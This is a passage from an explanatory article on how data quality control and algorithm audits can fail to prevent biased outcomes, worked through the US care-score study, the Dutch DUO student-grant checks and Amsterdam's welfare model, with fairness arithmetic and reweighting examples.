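# Limits of Data Quality Control and Algorithm Audits in Preventing Harm from AI

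## What data controls and algorithm audits are

Data quality control and algorithm audits are two ways of preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). In data quality control, developers check data for errors, gaps, bias and unwanted content, and correct it before a system learns from it. An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system against stated criteria. The system's maker, a client or an outsider can carry it out. Companies, regulators and public bodies rely on both methods in fields such as hiring, health care, welfare and policing. They often add written records of where the data came from and what the finished system is fit to do.

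Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers give a program many past examples, each with an answer attached, called a label. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels well, and the result is called a model. The model's rule comes from the examples rather than from the developers, so checking the data matters because faults in the examples can become faults in the rule. Audits are useful because some faults appear only once the model exists, or only once people use it.

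### One model, from old files to a decision

A city that cannot closely check every application for income support might build a model that scores each new application and flags the highest-scoring ones for an investigator. An official then decides whether to pay. Being flagged can harm applicants even if they are later approved. Amsterdam built such a model, and its investigators could request bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

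The work begins with collecting old application files. Error checks at this stage look for faults such as duplicate entries, impossible birth dates, missing incomes, or two people with the same name merged into one. They protect applicants from a model trained on faulty records. Coverage checks compare the people in the files with the people who actually apply. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls the problem of poor coverage "representation bias". The collection method may reach only some people (a smartphone app misses many older and poorer ones), or the population may have changed since the data were collected. Even a sample that matches the population exactly may include too few cases from a small group for the model to learn much about it. The paper's example is ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of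 which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

The team should also keep a provenance record of where the files came from, who collected or generated them, and under what terms. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) illustrates the need with a hypothetical hospital survey. The questions are vague, and one interviewer is quicker than the others to record anxiety. Anyone who pools the answers will conclude that patients in that interviewer's region are unusually anxious. A district office that once ran a campaign against benefit fraud would distort the city's files in the same way, and without a provenance record nobody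 could tell why fraud looked so common in that district.

Content filtering removes material that the model should not learn from. For the city, that might mean removing staff notes that contain insults or medical details. Developers who gather text and pictures from across the web have to do the same on a much larger scale. However, none of these checks removes what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, because an accurate record of an unfair past passes every test for accuracy, and the model will reproduce the unfairness.

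Next, each file needs a label. The city wants to predict which applications contain a fault, but it only has records of which ones an investigator judged to contain one. That judgment is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. If investigators used to look harder at some groups, the labels reflect that extra scrutiny as well as the applicants' mistakes. A team can have two caseworkers judge the same file separately and compare the answers, which catches carelessness and vague instructions but not an assumption that both caseworkers share.

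Collecting more data does not help here either. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and who improves the results for women by collecting more pictures of them. A colleague whose model rates women as less suitable for jobs also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. His labels are other people's ratings of the candidates, used in place of their actual qualifications, and more ratings from the same source contain the same prejudice.

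During training, the harm to prevent is that the model turns past treatment into a rule. Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity seems the obvious remedy. It often fails, because other columns, such as postcode, can stand in for the missing one; Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. One of their alternatives is reweighting, which leaves the labels alone and makes some examples count for more than others. The weight of an example depends on its group and its label:

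weight = (group's share of the data × label's share of the data) ÷ share of the data with both

Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women got the job. If sex and outcome were unrelated, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each successful woman gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for each unsuccessful woman, 0.75 for each successful man and 2 for the one unsuccessful man. With those weights, both sexes have a success rate of 60%.

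Reweighting assumes that the gap between the groups is something the model should not learn. Kamiran and Calders show that closing the gap generally reduces accuracy. For a model that gives only yes-or-no answers, accuracy falls in direct proportion to the reduction in the gap; for one that gives scores, it falls more slowly at first. But accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels reflect discrimination, some of the lost accuracy had no value, but if the gap is real, the model's predictions do get worse. The formula makes the same adjustment in either case.

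A single rule for everyone can go wrong even when the data are sound. For example, an irregular income may be a warning sign in a salaried applicant but normal in a self-employed one. Suresh and Guttag call this problem aggregation bias, and a team will find it only by looking at the groups separately.

At the testing stage, the team tries the model on files it held back from training. An overall accuracy figure can hide a high error rate in a small group of people, so a bias audit compares results or errors across groups. The test files need coverage checks as much as the training files do, because testing won't reveal the model's errors on a group that is missing from both.

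Once the city deploys the model, someone has to choose the score above which it flags a case. Over the following months, benefit rules change and different people apply. Audits of the running system look for harm that these changes can cause. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester et al., 2018), which presents a free toolkit for bias audits, recommends that developers audit while choosing between models, and that the client audit before accepting one and periodically afterwards.

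Finally, an official reads the file. The model estimated only that the application should be reviewed, but a busy official may take the flag as evidence of fraud. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of harm deployment bias, and give the example of a judge who interprets a risk score in a way its designers did not expect. Testing the model will not reveal this problem, so someone has to examine how the office uses the model, including the written instructions, how often officials overrule it, and what happens when an applicant objects.

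### Datasheets and model cards

People who take over a dataset or a model usually know little about the choices behind it. Two standard documents are meant to explain those choices, one for datasets and one for models.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. The city's team would have to explain whether its files are a representative sample and how it checked, what errors and duplicates it knows of, whether the people in the files consented, whether any material is confidential or offensive, and whether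 the raw data still exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a datasheet should explain how a team filled in missing values, so that the next user does not have to reverse-engineer the method, and recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet.

A datasheet is the dataset creators' own account. Gebru and colleagues state that it does not prove what a dataset contains, and they did not design it to track provenance or versions. They also opposed automating it, because it is partly meant to make creators stop and think, ideally before they collect any data.

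The model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, does the same job for the trained model in one or two pages. It has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups and conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics, including the thresholds for decisions
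- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The city's card might include warnings against using the score to refuse an application or applying the model to housing benefit. Mitchell and colleagues ask that the card's quantitative analyses give results for each group and for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that because the company hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. Auditors who check sex and race separately can make the same mistake.

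Both documents are widely cited, with more than 2,000 citations each according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), which also notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has adopted model cards. However, many cards leave out information that a cautious buyer would look for first. *MetaGAI* (2026), which presents a benchmark for generating such cards, cites an analysis of a large number of them in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) offers the explanation that, in a fast-moving industry where developers often work on several projects at once, people tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

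### Who audits, and what they can see

Audits differ first in who performs them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study of the field based on 152 survey responses and 10 interviews, distinguishes first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contract with the company. Staff have the best access and the best chance of getting a problem fixed, but companies seldom publish the findings. One exception became news in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The best-known third-party audit, by the newsroom ProPublica, found that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones.

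Contractors are hard to classify. The company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its product, but many researchers objected that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees had co-written it. In the stricter sense, a third party neither built nor bought the system. A client such as the city has a contract and can demand access, but it may also have promised its council that the model would work.

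The term "third-party" has no settled meaning in auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for independent auditors who would examine the most advanced AI companies from within, under agreed terms, with access to confidential material. They would verify a company's specific claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards.

What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate results it computes for a given input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) includes the ability to train the model further in white-box access, and uses "grey-box"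 for anything between black-box and white-box. It adds a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

A black-box auditor of the city's model could submit two applications that differ only in postcode and compare the scores. A white-box auditor could trace how the model uses the postcode. But someone has to read the documentation to learn that the label was an investigator's opinion.

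Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the flaw. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more favourable to it. An auditor can attribute the results of a black-box test to the system itself, the company need not reveal trade secrets, and the same test works on models with quite different designs. But they treat it as a minimum and accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The two positions are fairly close. They still differ on how far beyond the minimum an auditor needs to go, and companies resist going far. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need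 Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as a scale that runs from the final output inwards, layer by layer, and point out that the number of queries and the computing power available to the auditor also matter.

An audit may examine the organisation's procedures as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that a sound test of one component can lead to a false conclusion about the whole, because risk also comes from hardware, security and how a company makes decisions. They propose four levels of assurance, ranked by how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

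An audit's usefulness also depends on when it is done. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, observe that outsiders tend to audit a system after release, when it has already affected people, and often see only its outputs. They propose an internal audit that runs throughout development and can end in a decision to abandon the product. But a system audited before release will soon change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

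### Counting errors in two groups

A bias audit of the city's model would start with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's flags with which applications really needed investigating. In a hypothetical group of 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, careful checks have established which applications did. The share that needed investigating, called the base rate, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B.

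| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed checking (true positives) | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Flagged, did not need checking (false positives) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not flagged, needed checking (false negatives) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, did not need checking (true negatives) | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Four measures follow from these counts, using the definitions that Lighthouse Reports applied to Amsterdam's model.

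| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 25/100 = 25% | 40/100 = 40% | 65/200 = 32.5% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who should not be flagged | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/60 = 16.7% | 20/140 = 14.3% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 10/25 = 40% | 10/40 = 25% | 20/65 = 30.8% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% | 20/200 = 10% |

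Honest applicants in group B can complain that they are more likely to be investigated than honest applicants in group A, 16.7% against 12.5%. People in group A can reply that flags on their group are wrong more often, 40% of the time against 25%. The city can cite the last row to say that it treats the groups identically. All three calculations are correct. A model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise all four measures when the base rates differ. Auditors of hiring tools mostly compare selection rates. They divide a group's rate by that of the group selected most often to get the impact ratio.

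Saleiro and colleagues suggest choosing a measure by what happens to the people flagged. If the consequence can hurt them, as an investigation can, false positives matter most, so the most relevant measures are the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. If the city used its flags to offer help with the form, the people it missed would matter more. The model misses a quarter of those in each group who needed attention (5 of 20 and 10 of 40).

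The table also relies on information that a real office seldom has. Investigators normally check only the flagged files. The city can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share from those files, but the false positive rate also requires a count of the people whom the model correctly left unflagged. To estimate that count, someone must check a sample of unflagged files. Even then, whether a file "needed checking" is a caseworker's judgment, so the doubt about the labels also applies to the audit.

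Whether a control prevents harm in a given case depends on whether it can detect the harm, whether it is carried out properly, and whether anyone acts on the finding. A search for duplicate records, for example, would never reveal that the city's labels measured investigators' suspicion. A bias audit with only six people from group B in the test files would meet a formal requirement but establish almost nothing. And if the city learns that its model wrongly flags one group more often but changes nothing, applicants are no better off than they would be without the audit.

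## Two audits that found harm: US care scores and Dutch student grants

The best evidence for audits comes from cases where an audit exposed serious harm and the system's owner responded. In 2019, researchers showed that a score used to choose US patients for extra care favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients. In 2024, auditors showed that Dutch checks on student grants had fallen mainly on students with roots outside Europe.

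### A score that predicted costs instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

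They worked with a large academic hospital and had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Patients whose scores were in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score would be equally sick on average. To check this, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. In clinical measurements, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so the gap did not come from how doctors record diagnoses.

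The cause was the label the developers chose. They had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations in earlier research, including difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. Patients who go without treatment cost little, so the software scored them as if they were healthy.

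This system would have passed ordinary data checks. Insurance claims measure spending well, and the harm would have been the same even if the claims data had been complete, free of duplicates, representative of the patients and clearly sourced. The developers had also left race out of the inputs. Even a bias audit could have missed the problem if the auditor had compared predicted costs with actual costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score predicted spending about equally well for both. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". To see the error, an auditor needed a measure of illness that was not based on spending.

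Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap in health by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu present that figure as the effect of replacing cost with a better measure of need, which overstates what a new label could do. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, and a real model has to predict them. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

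| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but makes the model worse at finding expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the whole industry used the same label. For the same reasons, nobody had treated the choice as a mistake.

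Doctors made the final decision on most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process and needed no statistical correction such as reweighting.

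These figures describe one product as it was a decade ago and may not hold for the scores that hospitals use now. Obermeyer and colleagues document one change, a trial of the new label, which they and the manufacturer hoped to build into a later version. They also hoped that other manufacturers would follow. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote in August 2026 that most technical audits still take a system's target as given. They want auditors to name each proxy and ask why anyone thought it represented the real goal.

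### Points for living near your parents

DUO, the agency that pays student grants in the Netherlands, gave a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a fixed formula, with no machine learning, to decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* that DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

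DUO later hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit foundation, to examine the process. The formula appears in the foundation's first report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing prejudice":

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who lived close to their parents generally got more points. The adjustment depended on age records and on how long the student had lived away. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk. For example, if the part in brackets came to 60, a student at the lowest vocational level would score 72 and count as high risk, while a university student of the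 same age living the same distance from their parents would score 48 and count as average.

Officials had chosen these criteria around 2010 from experience and what they called common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but left no record of how they had picked those students. If they had picked students they already suspected, the weights would have reflected those suspicions.

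The score only ranked students. A DUO employee then went down each region's list, with names and addresses visible, and picked students for a home visit. Staff had written instructions to look for students registered near their parents, although the score already counted that distance, and to skip student houses.

In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misusing the grant, and that 367 of them had a migration background. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the education minister, halted use of the algorithm. The ministry hired the consultancy PwC to investigate, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit.

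The auditors needed data on students' origins, which DUO did not hold. DUO had offered this as a reassurance. "We don't know what a student's background is," a spokesman said, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). But without that data, DUO could not tell whether its checks affected one group more than others. PwC used migration figures for each postcode instead. Algorithm Audit refused to, because students may differ greatly from their neighbours, and its first report, in early 2024, did not measure bias by origin.

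Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, solved this problem because it records where people and their parents were born. DUO sent it the students' records, and the office returned only totals for groups, such as how many high-risk students had a parent born outside Europe. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. The auditors received totals for 1,401 groups, covering more than 300,000 students, and never saw any individual student's background.

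Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that in 2014, students with a non-European migration background made up 22% of grant recipients but 63% of those whom staff selected for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk score, 6.2 times as likely to be selected and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. The minister told parliament that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported.

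Education and distance had acted as proxies for origin. At the lowest vocational levels, 63% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Students with a non-European background also lived near their parents more often. They tended to be older, and the formula gave older students fewer points, but this effect was too small to cancel those of education and distance.

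In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, but staff selected them 3.6 times as often. Their high-risk rate was lower partly because DUO often had no address for the parents of students born outside Europe, and the formula then put those students in an "unknown" category. An auditor who tested only the formula's high-risk flags might have cleared it and missed the disparity in selection.

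The reason staff did so is less certain. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and thought the instructions could be responsible, but the question was outside its remit. PwC found that officials carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The ministry also acknowledged that students whose surnames did not sound Dutch were more likely to get a visit, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024).

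DUO had a serious argument that its process worked. Checks found misuse in 39% of selected cases in 2014 and 35% in 2019, against just under 4% in random samples. The ratios for 2014 also imply that a visit to a student with a non-European background was less likely to prove unfounded than a visit to a student of Dutch origin. This is the same conflict between measures as in the hypothetical welfare example. The figures don't show that students with a non-European background cheated more, because staff had searched much harder among them and the random samples, of 387 and 293 students, were too small to compare the groups. Those samples also gave little support to the formula. They showed a consistent link between misuse and some distances from the parents' home, but none for age, and a link for education in only one of the two years.

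Holstege and colleagues tested a method that might have let DUO notice the problem without data on origin. Their program sorts people into clusters by their characteristics and keeps splitting the cluster in which outcomes vary most. It then checks the differences on data it has not used. For 2014, it found a cluster of about 35,000 students, half of them high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two clusters. These students were mostly in vocational training and lived near their parents. Using totals from Statistics Netherlands, the researchers estimated that 41% of the cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

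The result is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because the program sorted students by the same three characteristics that the formula used and so was bound to recover something like the formula. It could identify students for DUO to ask about, but the link with origin still had to come from another source. Holstege and colleagues call the tool a starting point for human experts.

The minister and DUO's director-general apologised on 1 March 2024 for indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule had put one group at a disadvantage. DUO was to select students for checks at random instead, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and in November the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000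 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Also in November, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken European privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) went further than the government by calling the practice racial discrimination, and drew attention to plans to bring risk profiling back.

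### What the auditors had, and how long it took

Both teams had records of how the system had scored each person and what happened next. Obermeyer and colleagues also had each patient's race and a measure of the true outcome, illness. In the Dutch audit, Holstege and colleagues had students' origin only as group totals, and they knew whether the grant was justified only for the 3,179 students whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand. So they compared how often each group got a high-risk score, rather than how often the score was wrong.

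Both audits depended as much on the algorithms' owners as on the data. In the US, the hospital's records made the study possible, and the manufacturer confirmed a result it might have disputed. In the Netherlands, DUO acted under pressure from the press and parliament, and its auditors depended on the material it gave them. Algorithm Audit could not rule out that relevant documents were missing, and it had to revise its first report because DUO had mistakenly supplied data from the wrong years.

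Both audits came years after the algorithms were first used. The hospital's scores in the US study go back to 2013, at least six years before publication, although researchers had known for two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The Dutch formula was used for eleven years. Its criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and later in court judgments, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about the risk of bias before the press investigation.

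During that time, DUO had annual reports on effectiveness, privacy audits and checks on misuse, but none of them looked for bias. After a scandal in which the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, DUO reviewed its formula for discrimination. It checked only whether the formula used origin directly, and concluded that nothing needed to change. After journalists published the lawyers' figures, it took less than eleven months to obtain the totals that disproved this conclusion.

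## Amsterdam's welfare model: bias corrected in the data, then reversed in use

Unlike DUO, Amsterdam's welfare department tested its model for bias before relying on it. It found some, corrected the training data and tested again with good results. But when it tried the model on live applications in 2023, the errors fell mostly on the opposite groups. The city abandoned the model that November.

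### A model meant to investigate fewer people

When someone in Amsterdam applies for income support, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. He gave the figures for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first reading.

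The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias, and do better than its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people from falling into debt by receiving too much and having to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected in one internal document that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

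Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a particular applicant's score. But explaining one score does not show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another, which requires counting the mistakes for each group.

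The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and someone in a different department made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of Dutch government algorithms.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Each was labeled by whether the application had been worth investigating, a criterion the city admitted its staff could interpret subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records would inherit past biases. The records also didn't represent applications in general, because they covered only people the city had already decided to investigate. More than half were labeled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only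 about 7% of people.

### One model, biased against either group

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had chosen to judge fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation is a burden and that groups should bear it equally.

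By that standard the model failed. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

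Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their files, the model flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%). An auditor who used only this rate would have reported a bias against Dutch applicants, and the city might then have corrected its data in the opposite direction. The city had considered the measure and rejected it because the city judged that it concerned the efficiency of the flags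 more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applications that needed investigating. The true positive rate is the share of those applications that the model flags, so correctly flagged applications make up p × true positive rate of all the group's applications.

For every correct flag there are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. The false positive rate counts the same wrong flags as a share of the people who did not need investigating, who make up 1 − p of the group, so the last step is to divide by 1 − p:

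false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × true positive rate

We can calculate each group's base rate, the share of applicants who needed investigating, from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share who did not need investigating. That is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%. Subtracting the share wrongly flagged from the total share flagged, then dividing by the base rate, gives true positive rates of about 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants.

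Putting these numbers into the formula reproduces the published false positive rates:

- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.9%
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%

The first factor, which depends only on the base rate, is two-thirds larger for non-Dutch applicants. That outweighs their lower false discovery rate.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica had investigated. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica called the score biased, and the manufacturer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, and with those base rates equal reliability made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

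If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate, the formula gives them different false positive rates. The only exception for a useful model is when it never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both the false discovery rate and the false positive rate zero. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for scores that estimate probabilities. The theorem's conditions are that a score means the same thing in each group, that the average score among people who have the predicted trait is the same in each group, and that so is the average among people who lack it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem also applies to scores given by people, so a city cannot avoid the conflict by returning to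 caseworkers.

A more accurate model can reduce bias by one definition without increasing it by another, although Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. For example, with the same base rates of 47% and 60%, a better model might catch 80% of the applications that needed investigating in each group and wrongly flag 10% of the others. The false positive rates would then be equal. The false discovery rates would be 12.4% and 7.7%, closer together than the real model's 39.6% and 33.3%. The gaps in selection rate and false positive share would also shrink, though some inequality would remain.

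How much this matters depends on how equal the results have to be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that officials seldom need exact equality and might accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. With a tolerance that small, they found many possible models that came close to equality on three supposedly incompatible measures at once, even where base rates differed moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. The result is somewhat encouraging for a city that can build an accurate model. Amsterdam's first model missed more than half of the Dutch applications that needed investigating and about four in ten of the non-Dutch ones, so the city had much less room to come close to equality on several measures at once.

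The formula also reveals a weakness in the city's own measure, which counts wrong flags as a share of everyone in a group, including people who did need investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet the city's standard. But with these base rates, Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 38% for non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

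All of these calculations treat the staff's judgments as correct. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, this explains some of the difference between 47% and 60%, and the real false positive rates were further apart than those in the table.

### Reweighting the files

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They decided to reweight the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, the remedy that Kamiran and Calders had proposed. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 800 come from people with a Western nationality and 200 from people with a non-Western one, and 540 are labelled positive. If nationality and label were unrelated, 54% of each group would be positive, which is 432 Western and 108 non-Western files. The weight for each combination of nationality group and label is the expected number of files divided by the actual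 number.

| Files | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 400 | 432 | 1.08 |
| Western, did not | 400 | 368 | 0.92 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 140 | 108 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, did not | 60 | 92 | 1.53 |

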